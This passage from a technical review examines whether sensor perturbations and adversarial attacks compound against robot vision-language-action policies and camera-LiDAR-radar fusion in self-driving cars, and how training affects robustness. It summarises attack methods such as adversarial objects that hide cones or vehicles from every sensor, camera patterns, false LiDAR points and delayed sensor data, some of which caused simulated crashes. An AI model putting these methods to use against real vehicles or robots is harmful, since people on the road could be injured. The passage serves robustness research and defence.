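The success rate for every pair of perturbations is 3 to 13 points below the multiplicative baseline, but only seven pairs are below the additive one. With camera and noise perturbations together, 36.7% of trials succeed, which counts as an interaction on the multiplicative scale but as partial overlap on the additive scale. With background and camera perturbations together, 37.7% succeed, below both baselines.

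Fei and colleagues find the gap significant at the 0.05 level in 12 of the 15 pairs. Their test is probably too cautious. They use a chi-square test on the four success counts, which ignores that no count can exceed 2,000 and so overestimates how much high counts vary. With the ordinary binomial error of a success rate, all 15 shortfalls are significant at 0.05 if the trials are independent. The evidence against the additive baseline is weaker. Only two pairs, background with noise and background with camera, clearly exceed the margin of error for that comparison, which is about 3.5 points.

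Both of those pairs include a new background, which would rank as the least harmful of the six perturbations if each were tested alone. It lowers performance by 11 points when nothing else has changed, but by about 20 points when the camera has moved or the images are noisy.

Fei and colleagues conclude that the perturbations act as coupled noise in the network's internal features and expose entangled representations. Success rates can't establish this, because effects that add inside the policy can also push success under joint perturbation below both baselines, as in the earlier table of margins.

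### Do the same trials fail?

In the main comparison, the same model keeps 92.4% success under background changes rather than 85.8%, so the rate depends a good deal on which textures and scenes are in the test. If the joint trials drew harder settings than the single ones, they would show a shortfall even if the perturbations didn't interact. Sawada and Kasahara point out that the experiment doesn't link each joint trial to single trials with the same start and settings.

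The experiment tested six policies, including OpenVLA-OFT, from 400 matched starts at three perturbation strengths. Its six perturbations overlap with those of Fei and colleagues but also include errors in the arm's movements and reworded instructions.

For OpenVLA-OFT at the middle strength, 13.5% of starts were emergent failures, meaning the policy succeeded under each of the six perturbations alone but failed under all six together. Another 13.75% were compensated successes, where it failed under at least one perturbation alone but succeeded under the combination. More than a quarter of the outcomes changed, but the average moved by only a quarter of a point because the two kinds of change nearly cancelled out. For other policies, emergent failures outnumbered compensated successes. At the same strength, VLA-JEPA's joint success rate was 11 points below the share of starts that survived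 each perturbation alone. At the mildest strength, VLA-JEPA failed only 13% of the joint trials, but three quarters of those failures were emergent.

Some of this turnover may be chance. Three of the six policies, including VLA-JEPA, choose their actions partly at random, so the same trial can end differently when repeated. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the experiment for these three and found that the rates of emergent failure and compensated success changed by less than 3 points. But stable rates don't rule out chance, because purely random outcomes would also produce them. A better control would rerun the single-perturbation trials unchanged and count how many starts end differently. This objection doesn't apply to OpenVLA-OFT, whose actions aren't random.

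The two studies seem to disagree about OpenVLA-OFT. In one, all 15 pairs fell below the multiplicative baseline, but at Sawada and Kasahara's middle strength, the joint success rate was higher than the product of the six single rates. Their product leaves out clean success, which explains part of the disagreement, and correcting for it would raise the prediction by about 18%. The rest could come from the different perturbations, or from some starts being vulnerable to several perturbations. More starts succeeded under all six single perturbations than independence predicts, by 4.6 points at the mildest strength.

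### One sensor, perturbed twice

None of the 15 pairs is an attack on two sensors. A new background, different light, extra objects and a new starting pose all change the scene, and working cameras capture the new scene correctly. Moving the third-person camera changes how the scene maps onto the image, and noise corrupts the image. So only the pair that combines camera movement with noise interferes with measurement twice. Both of those changes reach the policy through its cameras, and they interact on only one scale.

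Nobody optimized these perturbations to make the policy fail, either, so the results can't show how much its performance would drop if an attacker made two different sensors give consistent false readings.

A robot arm has another kind of sensor, the encoders that measure its joint angles. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark of hardware faults, simulates errors in the arm state reported to the policy. It notes that a real encoder error would be worse than the simulated one. The low-level loop that moves the joints uses the same encoders, so one biased encoder gives false readings to both the policy and the loop that carries out its commands.

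### Blacking out one camera or both

Fei and colleagues came closest to a two-sensor test when they replaced camera images with black frames. When they blacked out only the third-person image, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials. When they blacked out the wrist camera as well, success fell to nearly zero.

This looks like strong compounding, but we can't confirm it because the condition with only the wrist camera black is missing. Suppose the model with 43.6% has a clean success rate of 97%. If it still succeeded 80% of the time with a black wrist image, the multiplicative baseline for a double blackout would be 36%, and a result near zero would indicate a large interaction. If it succeeded only 10% of the time, the baseline would be 4.5%, and a result near zero would be about what two unrelated faults should produce.

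*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports figures for each camera. It removes one view at a time instead of blackening it, so the comparison is approximate. The last column shows the multiplicative baseline calculated from its results.

| Model | Both views | Third-person view removed | Wrist view removed | Multiplicative baseline, both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0% | 43.2% | 15.3% | 6.8% |
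| π0 | 92.5% | 48.8% | 7.6% | 4.0% |
| π0.5 | 97.2% | 43.3% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| FastWAM | 98.8% | 19.7% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

These models depend so heavily on the wrist camera that they rarely succeed without it. The double blackout can therefore lower their success rate only slightly further, and the additive baseline is negative for all four models. A collapse to zero is weak evidence of compounding, because any policy that needs to see what it is picking up would be expected to fail in a double blackout.

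*LIBERO-VPro* also tests the policies with outdated images from one camera while the other stays current. For OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, an outdated third-person view does more harm than a missing one. The difference is largest for π0.5, which succeeds in 21.4% of trials with the outdated view and 43.3% without that view. False readings can evidently do more harm than missing ones, so blackouts probably understate what an attacker could do. But outdated images also lower success so much that the multiplicative baseline for two outdated cameras would be under 8% for all four models.

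A more informative experiment would use weaker faults, so that each camera fault alone left 70% to 80% of trials successful and joint success had room to fall below those baselines. *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) already uses this design on a physical robot, comparing healthy cameras with interruptions of the third-person view, the wrist view and all cameras. But it runs only 10 trials per condition on each of four tasks, and with 40 trials, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points.

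### More perturbations at once

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) went beyond pairs in *VLA-GAUGE*, testing 12 VLAs on 270 simulated scenarios with 50 trials each. They scored each model by the percentage of its undisturbed performance that it kept. They sorted perturbations into three categories (visual information, spatial structure and control) and tested one combination from a single category, one from two categories and one from all three.

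| Categories | Perturbations in the combination | Mean score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| control | errors in the arm's movements, changed starting pose | 16.5 | X-VLA, 52.4 |
| control and spatial | errors in the arm's movements, size of the target object, shifted image, vertical camera change | 8.5 | π0.5, 17.7 |
| all three | errors in the arm's movements, size of the target object, shifted image, background, blocked image areas, light direction, object colour, image noise | 2.9 | GR00T 1.5, 7.7 |

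Xiao and colleagues conclude that the loss grows as a combination includes perturbations from more categories. They also stress that no model is best in every setting. X-VLA ranks first under the two control perturbations but near the bottom under all eight.

Even unrelated perturbations would do more damage in larger groups, so the fall in average score from 16.5 under two perturbations to 2.9 under eight doesn't show that they compound. If all of them were independent and equally harmful, a model that keeps a share $r$ of its performance under two would keep $r^2$ under four and $r^4$ under eight. Applying this to each of the 12 models predicts average scores of about 5 under four and 1 under eight. The measured averages are higher, at 8.5 and 2.9.

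That comparison is only a rough guide, because the perturbations aren't equally harmful and the combinations aren't nested. The changed starting pose, which was the most damaging single perturbation in the 15-pair experiment, appears only in the smallest combination. Much of the first drop also comes from two models. π0.5 falls from 43.0 to 17.7 and X-VLA from 52.4 to 3.5, while the other ten average 10.3 under two perturbations and about 8 under four. GR00T 1.5 does better under four than under two.

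The way the combinations were selected makes the scores even harder to interpret. Xiao and colleagues first picked the individual settings that hurt two of the 12 models, π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA, the most or separated them the most. They then tested combinations on those two models in 18 of the scenarios and kept the most harmful candidate that didn't reduce both models to zero. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses with limited resources, and it is somewhat closer to an attacker's search than random perturbations are. But because the combinations were chosen for the damage they did, a typical pair or group of four may be much milder.

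The single-perturbation results cover only π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA, and they vary too much with the setting to give a usable baseline. The two models' average score ranges from 13.6 to 89.0 for different starting poses and from 30.4 to 90.9 for errors in movement. Multiplying the two ranges gives a baseline between 4 and 81 for the two perturbations combined. The models' measured average of 27.9 falls within that range, so it doesn't show whether the combination is worse than the separate effects would predict.

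### Training on combinations

Training on single perturbations can make a model much more robust to those perturbations. Fei and colleagues collected over 20,000 successful demonstrations, in separate sets for different kinds of variation, and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its success rate with a changed third-person camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. With a changed starting pose, which the demonstrations didn't include, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. They did not test the trained model on the 15 pairs, so it is unknown whether single-perturbation training narrows the gap.

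Robustness to changes in one camera may not extend to another camera on the same robot. *LIBERO-RIG* tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT whose training had varied the third-person camera but not the wrist camera. When the benchmark rotated the wrist camera by 1° to 15° and shifted it by 2 to 30 mm, this version scored no better than the ordinary one. This bears directly on whether single-sensor robustness carries over, although the perturbation is a misplaced mount rather than an attack, and the test moves only one camera at a time.

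Xiao and colleagues compared training on combinations with training on single perturbations. For the group of four perturbations in the table above, they took 56 scenarios in which all 12 models had failed completely, trained π0.5 on 45 of them and kept the other 11 for testing. They also made four variants of each training scenario by changing the value of one perturbation at a time, which gave 225 training scenarios and 11,250 successful demonstrations. This training raised π0.5's score on the 11 test scenarios by 31.8 points, compared with 10.9 points for training on the larger set of single-perturbation demonstrations from Fei and colleagues.

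The gap is large, but it has at least three possible causes. The policy may have learned something from seeing perturbations together, it may have benefited from training on the same combination used in the test, or the difference may come from which perturbations each training set contains. The single-perturbation set varies objects, background, light, camera, instructions and image noise, but it doesn't include errors in the arm's movements or resized target objects, which are two of the four perturbations in the test. A policy trained on that set could do badly on the combination just because it had never seen those two.

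A fair comparison would need a third copy of π0.5 trained on the same four perturbations one at a time, with the same scenarios and number of demonstrations. Testing both copies on a combination neither had seen would show whether the benefit generalizes. Rowe and colleagues came closer to this control with their image classifiers.

### Camera and microphone attacks

The perturbations so far were accidents or simulated wear. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate attacks on two kinds of sensor. Their robot arm receives images from cameras and spoken instructions through a microphone, and speech-recognition software turns the speech into text. Six attacks corrupt the image by washing it out, blurring it, overlaying a picture, adding or distorting bands of colour, or joining parts of the frame wrongly. Two attacks corrupt the instruction by drowning it out or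 adding a false command at the end.

Lu and colleagues tested four VLAs under one camera or microphone attack at a time, so their results show that both sensors are vulnerable but not whether the attacks compound. For adversarial training, they mixed camera attacks into 30% of the training data and tested the trained models on the same six kinds of camera attack. OpenVLA's success rate on one group of tasks under moderate blur rose from 0% to 66.6%, but they report no microphone results for the trained models.

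Their figures cover three of the four conditions, enough to calculate what a joint attack would have to beat. The table shows this calculation for OpenVLA-OFT on three of LIBERO's task groups. The blur is moderate for the object and long tasks and strong for the spatial tasks.

| Tasks | No attack | Blurred image | Instruction drowned out | Multiplicative baseline | Additive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
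| object | 98.4% | 51.0% | 97.6% | 50.6% | 50.2% |
| spatial | 97.6% | 90.8% | 61.2% | 56.9% | 54.4% |
| long | 94.5% | 36.2% | 80.8% | 31.0% | 22.5% |

The object tasks would make the best test. Losing the instruction barely affects performance there because, as Lu and colleagues explain, each scene goes with one instruction, so the policy can infer the task from the picture. Fei and colleagues also found little effect when they gave the model a blank instruction. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, the arm usually went for the original one.

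If the policy relies on the picture in place of the missing instruction, blurring the picture should remove that substitute. Success under both attacks would then fall well below 50%, and the drop would count as an interaction on either scale because the two baselines are almost equal. If the policy recognizes the scene despite the blur, or never uses the instruction, success should stay near 50%. The experiment would only require applying the two existing attacks in the same trials.

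The type of microphone attack would matter too. OpenVLA-OFT completes 97.6% of object tasks when Lu and colleagues drown out the instruction, but none when they append a command not to move. π0 completes 27.2% of these tasks when the instruction is drowned out and 90.2% with the appended command. An attacker combining a microphone attack with a camera attack would therefore need to append the false command against OpenVLA-OFT but drown out the instruction against π0.

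The physical robot would be a poor place to start testing paired attacks, at least at the study's attack strengths. Lu and colleagues ran 10 trials per condition on a real arm. In 19 of the 24 combinations of model and camera attack, the arm failed every trial, so adding a microphone attack could not lower its success rate further.

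## Experiments with camera, LiDAR and radar fusion in vehicles

Researchers who study self-driving cars have designed attacks on two or three sensors at once and tested them against software that combines those sensors, which the drone and robot-arm experiments mostly have not done. Most of the car experiments measure whether the software detects an obstacle, and very few let the car drive. The success rates below come from tests on detectors from 2022 or earlier, so they may not hold for current ones.

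### Early and late fusion

In late fusion, one network detects objects in the camera image and another detects them in the LiDAR points, the 3D positions where laser light reflected back. A set of rules or another network then merges the two lists. In early fusion, a single network combines the sensors' data before it detects anything. It may merge raw measurements, such as by attaching a distance to each pixel, or features, the intermediate numbers that a network computes from each sensor's data.

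Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, explain why industry has often preferred late fusion with fixed rules, even though early fusion can be more accurate. With late fusion, engineers can replace one detector without changing the other, trace a mistake to its source and add safety rules by hand. Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems, both use late fusion with fixed rules.

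Engineers also treat fusion itself as a defence. As Cao and colleagues describe the argument, an attacker is unlikely to compromise every sensor, and as long as one remains uncompromised, some fusion algorithm could rely on it to defeat the attack. But the algorithm would have to identify that sensor, and it cannot do so by majority vote when the LiDAR shows an obstacle and the camera shows an empty road. The defence can therefore fail if the attacker compromises every sensor or if the algorithm relies on a compromised one.

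### One object in front of every sensor

Cao and colleagues tried to attack every sensor with a single object. They started with 3D models of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car, and computed small changes to their shapes that would make both the camera network and the LiDAR network miss the object. They changed shape rather than colour because colour barely affects LiDAR, while a change in shape alters both the camera's pixels and the LiDAR's points.

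The researchers inserted the altered objects into 100 recorded driving scenes, 7 m ahead of the car, and tested four pairings of a LiDAR detector with a camera detector. They counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object, so no rule for merging the detectors' outputs could have recovered it. The detectors found the ordinary cone, bench and toy car every time, but missed the altered cone and bench in every scene and the altered toy car in 91% to 97% of them. Random changes of about the same size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so the size of the changes alone doesn't explain why the detectors missed it.

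The effect also appeared in physical tests. In a scale model of a road with a real camera and a real LiDAR, both detectors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, but missed the ordinary cone at only one. In a full-size test of the LiDAR alone, the detector found an altered cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box.

Cao and colleagues suggested adding radar as a safeguard but warned that changes in an object's shape might affect it too. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, then attacked camera, LiDAR and radar together with one type of object. Two small objects of this type were enough to keep another vehicle continuously hidden from the perception system of a real test vehicle. A majority vote among the three sensors offers no protection when one object can affect them all.

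The sensors' readings of a shared object agree because they have the same physical cause. In the formula for a falsified satellite reading, the attacker's addition $a$ would be zero, because the object changes the true scene $x$ and each sensor measures that scene correctly from its own position on the car. An attacker who falsified the camera and the LiDAR separately would have to keep their readings consistent as the car moved. With a real object, the readings stay consistent because both follow from the laws of optics.

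The error occurs only after the sensors have measured the object, when each network fails to recognize it. Both lists of detected objects omit it, so comparing them reveals no conflict. However, the LiDAR still returns points from the object's location, so a check for any solid matter in the car's path, recognized or not, might catch the attack.

None of this shows that the attack has to fool both sensors. If the fusion rules accept an obstacle that either detector finds, they work like the braking rule with two distance sensors, and the attack must fool both to have any effect. But if the rules favour LiDAR, fooling the LiDAR detector may be enough, and the camera part of the attack adds nothing. This second case is plausible, because *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports that an earlier LiDAR-only attack worked on Apollo because Apollo gave more weight to its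 LiDAR results.

A simulator could settle the question by showing the altered cone to one sensor and the ordinary cone to the other. Cao and colleagues ran one condition with the ordinary cone for both sensors and one with the altered cone for both, so these two mixed conditions would complete the four-condition test.

The requirement that both detectors fail also helps the defender. When Cao and colleagues retrained only the camera detector on images of altered benches, the success rate of the joint attack fell to 69%, though nobody had improved the LiDAR detector. That was close to the best result of any defence they tried. (They left out certified defences, which at the time covered only small changes to flat images.)

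### The same attack aimed at one sensor or both

Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, come closest to a full four-condition test. They computed the shape and colouring of an object that would hide a vehicle from MMF, a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR features, when placed on the vehicle's roof. The same object had to work for every vehicle in a dataset. They used KITTI, with about 12,000 vehicles, and their own dataset, XENITH, with about 78,000.

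For the single-sensor attacks, they optimized the object only for its effect through that sensor's branch of the network. The object still appeared in the other sensor's data, since a real object can't be visible to just one of them. They also tested objects of random shape and colour, which can serve as the no-attack condition. The table gives the share of previously detected vehicles that the detector lost, with baselines calculated from the first three rows.

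| Object on the roof | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|
| random | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| aimed at LiDAR | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| aimed at the camera | 26.1% | 42.8% |
| aimed at both | 32.8% | 43.2% |
| multiplicative baseline for both | 27.9% | 45.5% |
| additive baseline for both | 28.4% | 47.3% |

On KITTI, the joint attack hides about 4 percentage points more vehicles than even the additive baseline predicts, so it compounds in the strictest sense. On XENITH, it hides fewer vehicles than either baseline predicts and barely more than the camera attack alone. The false detections that the objects cause in empty places are also slightly above the additive baseline on KITTI and slightly below it on XENITH.

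The KITTI excess is fragile because it disappears under another reasonable choice of control. If the control is an empty roof, no vehicles are lost by definition, and the additive baseline rises to about 34%, just above the measured rate. The random object is still the better control, because using an empty roof counts the ordinary effect of carrying something on the roof twice.

An excess would also be hard to interpret here. The joint object is a new object optimized for both sensors at once, not a combination of the LiDAR and camera objects, so part of the excess could come from better coordination rather than from any interaction inside the detector. A single shape also has to work against both sensors, which could reduce the joint object's effect. And each attack figure comes from a single optimized object, so another run of the optimization might give a different gap, even with thousands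 of vehicles in the test.

The camera accounts for most of the damage in both datasets, and Tu and colleagues conclude that adding a camera to a LiDAR detector makes it more vulnerable. Fusion helps a great deal against an attack on LiDAR, which on KITTI hides 31.9% of vehicles from the LiDAR-only detector but only 8.0% from the fused one. But the fused detector can also be attacked through the camera, which the LiDAR-only detector doesn't use. On KITTI, the worst single-sensor attack on the fused detector hides 26.1% of vehicles, a little less than the 31.9% for the LiDAR-only detector. On XENITH it hides 42.8%, against 23.8% for the LiDAR-only detector.

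Attackers who don't have the exact detector lose much of their advantage. Tu and colleagues optimized an object on one dataset and tested it against the detector for the other dataset. It caused a missed vehicle or a false detection in 17% to 18% of cases, compared with 8% to 9% for random objects and 35% to 50% for an object optimized for the detector being tested.

### When one sensor is enough

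Cheng and colleagues attacked fusion through the camera alone. They chose the camera because attackers can alter images more cheaply than LiDAR data, even though it seemed the less promising target. Detectors that locate objects in 3D get most of their accuracy from LiDAR, and random noise in the LiDAR points hurts them more than random noise in the image. DeepInteraction, one of the six fusion detectors they tested, scores 0.692 with LiDAR alone and 0.699 with a camera added. (The score is mean average precision, or mAP, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a detector for finding objects, placing them correctly and not inventing any.)

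Cheng and colleagues computed a coloured pattern and inserted it into the camera images as if it were attached to the back of a car, leaving the LiDAR data unchanged. DeepInteraction's confidence that the car was there fell from 0.658 to 0.110. Across the six fusion detectors, average confidence fell from 0.728 to 0.156, below the 0.3 required for a valid detection. This was a 79% drop, compared with 90% for a detector that used only cameras. The LiDAR data still showed the whole car but did very little to preserve the detectors' confidence.

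A sensor's contribution when its data is accurate is a poor guide to the harm it can cause when its data is false. Tests with random noise would have ranked the camera as the safer sensor to lose, but an attacker would have found it the more damaging one to target.

The effect also depends on network details unrelated to fusion. A pattern on the road surface, away from any object, cut the mAP of two detectors from 0.824 to 0.353 and from 0.886 to 0.553, but changed the scores of the other four fusion detectors by less than 2%. Both vulnerable detectors process images with a transformer, whose attention mechanism lets distant parts of an image influence one another. When Cheng and colleagues retrained one of them with a more local image network, its sensitive regions shrank towards the objects.

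An attacker can also defeat camera-LiDAR fusion by falsifying only the LiDAR data. In 2022 Hallyburton and colleagues published the frustum attack, which adds false LiDAR points that are consistent with the unaltered camera image. An image fixes an object's direction but not its distance. False points anywhere in the frustum, the widening region that extends from the lens through the object's outline, can therefore suggest an object at the wrong distance without contradicting the image. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* lists six types of detector that the attack has compromised, three that use LiDAR alone and three that fuse it with a camera. It also lists three specialized defences that the attack evaded.

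The estimation proofs show that an attacker needs to control only the sensors that respond to the false change. The camera barely responds to a change in distance along its line of sight, so it is little help here, and the car effectively relies on its one other sensor to measure that distance.

These results mean that stronger evidence is needed to show that attacks on cameras and LiDAR compound. A joint attack that hides nearly every obstacle is no evidence of compounding if an attack on the camera alone would have hidden them too. A study of a joint attack therefore has to test the single attacks as well, on the same detector and scenes and with the same limits on what the attacker may change. The difference in success rate between the joint attack of Cao and colleagues and the camera attack of Cheng and colleagues wouldn't be meaningful, because the first changed shape but not colour,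 the second changed colours freely within its pattern, and the two were tested against different detectors.

To reveal an interaction, each attack must also be weak enough on its own that combining them could do more damage, as with the blacked-out robot cameras. The camera attack of Cheng and colleagues already pushes confidence well below the detection threshold, so adding a LiDAR attack could hide few additional cars.

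### Training against attacks on one sensor

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied how including attacks on only one sensor in training affects a fused detector. This is the closest vehicle perception research comes to testing whether single-sensor robustness carries over.

They built their detectors from YOLOv4, a network that draws flat boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists in an image. They converted the LiDAR points into a depth image, so that nearly the same network could take the camera, the LiDAR or both. Their early version stacks the two images at the input. Their late version computes features from each sensor separately and joins them shortly before the output. (In the terms used above, both are forms of early fusion, because neither merges finished lists of objects.)

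The attacks changed every pixel slightly or moved every LiDAR point a small distance. A restricted version changed only the pixels or points inside the boxes around cars, which is closer to what an attacker could do in the physical world.

Before any adversarial training, early fusion scored an mAP of 0.361 and late fusion 0.350 on undisturbed scenes from the Waymo driving dataset, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for LiDAR alone. At this stage, the fused detectors also generally held up better than a single-sensor detector when both faced the same attack on that sensor, which agrees with the LiDAR results of Tu and colleagues. Fusion usually reduces the effect of an attack on any given sensor, but it also lets the attacker choose which sensor to target.

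Adversarial training on one sensor then undid much of this. The table summarizes how robustness changed relative to the same detector without such training.

| Attacks in training | Fusion | Attacks on the same sensor | Attacks on the other sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole image | early | less robust, except to very strong attacks | much less robust |
| whole image | late | more robust to whole-image attacks only | much less robust |
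| all LiDAR points | early | more robust to attacks on all points, less robust to attacks inside car boxes | usually less robust |
| LiDAR points inside car boxes | late | less robust to attacks inside car boxes | about the same |

Wang and colleagues call the effects in the last column cross-channel externalities. They only partly match what the reliance hypothesis predicts. Under that hypothesis, a detector trained only on attacked images should learn to depend more on LiDAR, which would make it more robust to image attacks and less robust to LiDAR attacks. The late version with whole-image training and the early version trained with attacks on all LiDAR points both fit the hypothesis. But the early version with whole-image training became less robust to both kinds of attack, which a shift in reliance can't explain.

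Part of the table has a simpler explanation, which is that adversarial training made the detectors worse in general. After whole-image training, the late version drew a box much larger than the car in one example, and the early version's score on undisturbed Waymo scenes fell from 0.361 to 0.200. A detector that starts at 0.200 will tend to score lower than the original under any attack, including one on LiDAR, even if it has not become more sensitive to LiDAR. Suppose a LiDAR attack lowers the original's score from 0.361 to 0.180 and the retrained detector's from 0.200 to 0.150. The retrained detector scores lower, but it has kept 75% of its starting score, compared with about 50% for the original.

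Wang and colleagues plot the raw scores. Comparing the share of its undisturbed score that each model keeps under attack would distinguish between the two explanations. KITTI is the better dataset for this comparison because training reduced performance less there. The table gives the scores on undisturbed KITTI scenes.

| Attacks in training | Early fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.478 | 0.450 |
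| whole image | 0.411 | 0.403 |
| image inside car boxes | 0.441 | 0.422 |
| all LiDAR points | 0.398 | 0.403 |
| LiDAR points inside car boxes | 0.412 | 0.417 |
| whole image and all LiDAR points | 0.424 | 0.405 |
| image and LiDAR inside car boxes | 0.446 | 0.428 |

Wang and colleagues report that the robustness results on the two datasets are highly consistent. Whole-image training lowered the early version's score by only 14% on KITTI, compared with 45% on Waymo, so general deterioration probably doesn't fully explain the results. The test sets are small, though, with 202 scenes from Waymo and 118 from KITTI.

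The last two rows of the table show joint training, in which both sensors were attacked at once. For the early version, this reduces accuracy less than the corresponding training on either sensor alone. It also removes some of the harm to robustness. The early version becomes somewhat more robust than the original to attacks on the whole image and on all LiDAR points. The late version is still less robust than the original to image attacks, and every fused detector is less robust to LiDAR attacks inside car boxes. Oddly, joint training with restricted attacks almost always gives better results than with unrestricted ones, even against unrestricted attacks.

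All the attacks in these comparisons target one sensor at a time. The comparisons show that joint training can undo some of the damage that single-sensor training does, but not whether it protects a detector when both sensors are attacked at once.

Tu and colleagues did test that and report a far larger benefit. They retrained their fused detector on XENITH while continually updating an object that attacked both sensors. The attack success rate fell from 49.8% to 15.0%, and to 10.8% when they also added a step that removes noise from the image features. Accuracy on undisturbed scenes fell by less than a point. The benefit was probably larger than the modest gains of Wang and colleagues because the threat was narrower. A rooftop object can alter only a small region of the scene, and Tu and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of object. They warn that the protection may not extend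 to other kinds. They also didn't train a version of the detector on objects that attack only one sensor, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from attacking both.

### Readings from different moments

The retraining by Tu and colleagues was much better at restoring missed vehicles than at removing false ones. The full defence cut missed vehicles from 43.2% to 3.6%, but false detections only from 11.8% to 7.5%. They attribute the remaining false detections partly to timing. A camera captures its image in an instant, while a LiDAR scan takes longer. The car moves during the scan, so the matching of LiDAR points to pixels is slightly inaccurate for points recorded just before or after the image.

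An error of a few pixels can matter a great deal because things that are far apart in space can be next to each other in an image. A pixel on a nearby rooftop object may be matched to a LiDAR point on something far behind it. The detector then combines the rooftop object's features with the distant point's position and reports a vehicle at that position.

This kind of mismatch arises even without an attack, but an attacker can enlarge it by delaying one sensor's data. Every reading is genuine, so checks for false data find nothing, but the car is combining readings from different moments. When the car is moving, this can lead to a collision or to phantom braking, where the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there.

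Suppose a LiDAR completes ten scans per second and a car approaches at 20 m/s. If the LiDAR data arrives one scan late, it shows the car 2 m from its current position. The fusion network then has to combine a current camera image with LiDAR points that are off by nearly half the length of a car.

If both sensors are late by the same amount, their data agree again, as they do when both have the same bias. The detector then gets a coherent picture of the scene as it was a tenth of a second ago and may well find the car more easily than when only the LiDAR is late, so two delays could harm detection less than one. But the picture is still out of date, which matters for driving. In the driving experiments by Xiong and Chang, the one policy with a sizeable difference collided more often when both inputs were late than when one was. Whether delays compound can therefore depend on whether one counts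 missed objects or collisions.

### From missed objects to collisions

Detection scores are an uncertain guide to what the car will do, and they can mislead in both directions.

Detection scores can exaggerate the danger. Tu and colleagues count a vehicle as detected only if the predicted box and the true box share at least 70% of the area they jointly cover. If a delay makes a 4.5 m long car appear 2 m out of place, the boxes overlap by 2.5 m out of a combined 6.5 m, or 38%. This counts as a missed vehicle, although a planner that received the box would probably still slow down.

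Average scores can also understate the danger of an attack. When Cheng and colleagues hid a single car, the mAP for all the other objects in the scene stayed at about 0.95. A score averaged over the whole scene would barely change, even if the hidden car were directly ahead and missing it could cause a crash.

How long an error lasts also matters, because a car processes many frames as it approaches an obstacle, and one detection in time may be enough for it to brake. Cao and colleagues' altered cone went undetected about 96% of the time, averaged over positions from 5 to 35 m away. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the cone would go undetected for 20 frames in a row only 44% of the time. But consecutive frames show the same cone from almost the same angle, so misses are likely to come in long runs, and a success rate for separate frames doesn't measure how long those runs are.

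Cao and colleagues tested whether the errors last long enough to cause a crash by having Apollo drive a car in a simulator. The car approached a cone in the middle of a single-lane road at 30 km/h. It stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100 runs and hit the altered cone in all 100. According to the logs, neither detector found the altered cone in any frame, so the errors did last long enough. The 100 runs repeat one scenario with small random variations, so they show that the attack can cause a crash but not how often it would on other roads or at other speeds.

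In their simulator test, Cheng and colleagues measured how well a detector found pedestrians near a pattern on the road at an intersection. The detector's average precision fell from 0.457 to 0.184, but they didn't measure whether the car would have hit anyone. The drop doesn't necessarily mean a collision, because such a pattern may work only at short range. In a separate test on recorded scenes, a larger pattern reduced the detector's mAP by 59% to 71% at 7 to 9 m, but by less than 1% at 10 m. They designed the attack for a stationary car, for instance one at a traffic light. A car approaching from farther away would have detected the pedestrians before the pattern took effect, and if its software tracked them from frame to frame, it might stop in time.

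## Training and certification against several corrupted sensors

An attacker can choose to corrupt two sensors, and a single object on the road can mislead camera, LiDAR and radar together. Designers of fused systems nevertheless often assume that only one sensor will be wrong at a time, which is reasonable for accidents. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) points out that a car's sensors fail under different conditions, since cameras work poorly at night while LiDAR and radar work well. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) argues that several sensors seldom fail together unless something physical links them.

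### Balancing two sensors

Kim and Ghosh start from a linear model with two sensors. Sensor 1 measures $z_1$ and $z_3$, sensor 2 measures $z_2$ and $z_3$, and the model has to predict $\beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \beta_3 z_3$. The model can put weight $g_1$ on sensor 1's measurement of $z_3$ and $g_2$ on sensor 2's, and any split with $g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3$ gives exact predictions on clean data. Under noise, the error depends on the split. With independent noise of variance 1 on each input from a noisy sensor, the expected squared error is $\beta_1^2 + g_1^2$ when sensor 1 is noisy, $\beta_2^2 + g_2^2$ when sensor 2 is noisy, and the sum of the two when both are. The table lists these errors for $\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta_2 = 2$ and $\beta_3 = 3$.

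| Weights on the shared quantity | Error, sensor 1 noisy | Error, sensor 2 noisy | Error, both noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 3.25 | 6.25 | 9.5 |
| 2 and 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The equal division is best against noise on both sensors, and the second division is best against the worse of the two single faults, so the two goals conflict slightly. Against a worst-case attack with a fixed limit per input, they don't conflict in this example, because the joint damage is the same for both divisions. But a linear model has fixed weights, so it can't learn to rely more on whichever sensor looks healthy, the behaviour that might make single-sensor training backfire.

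For deep networks, Kim and Ghosh train on the largest loss that noise on any one sensor causes:

$$\max_i \; \mathcal{L}\big(y, f(x_1, \ldots, x_i + \epsilon_i, \ldots, x_n)\big)$$

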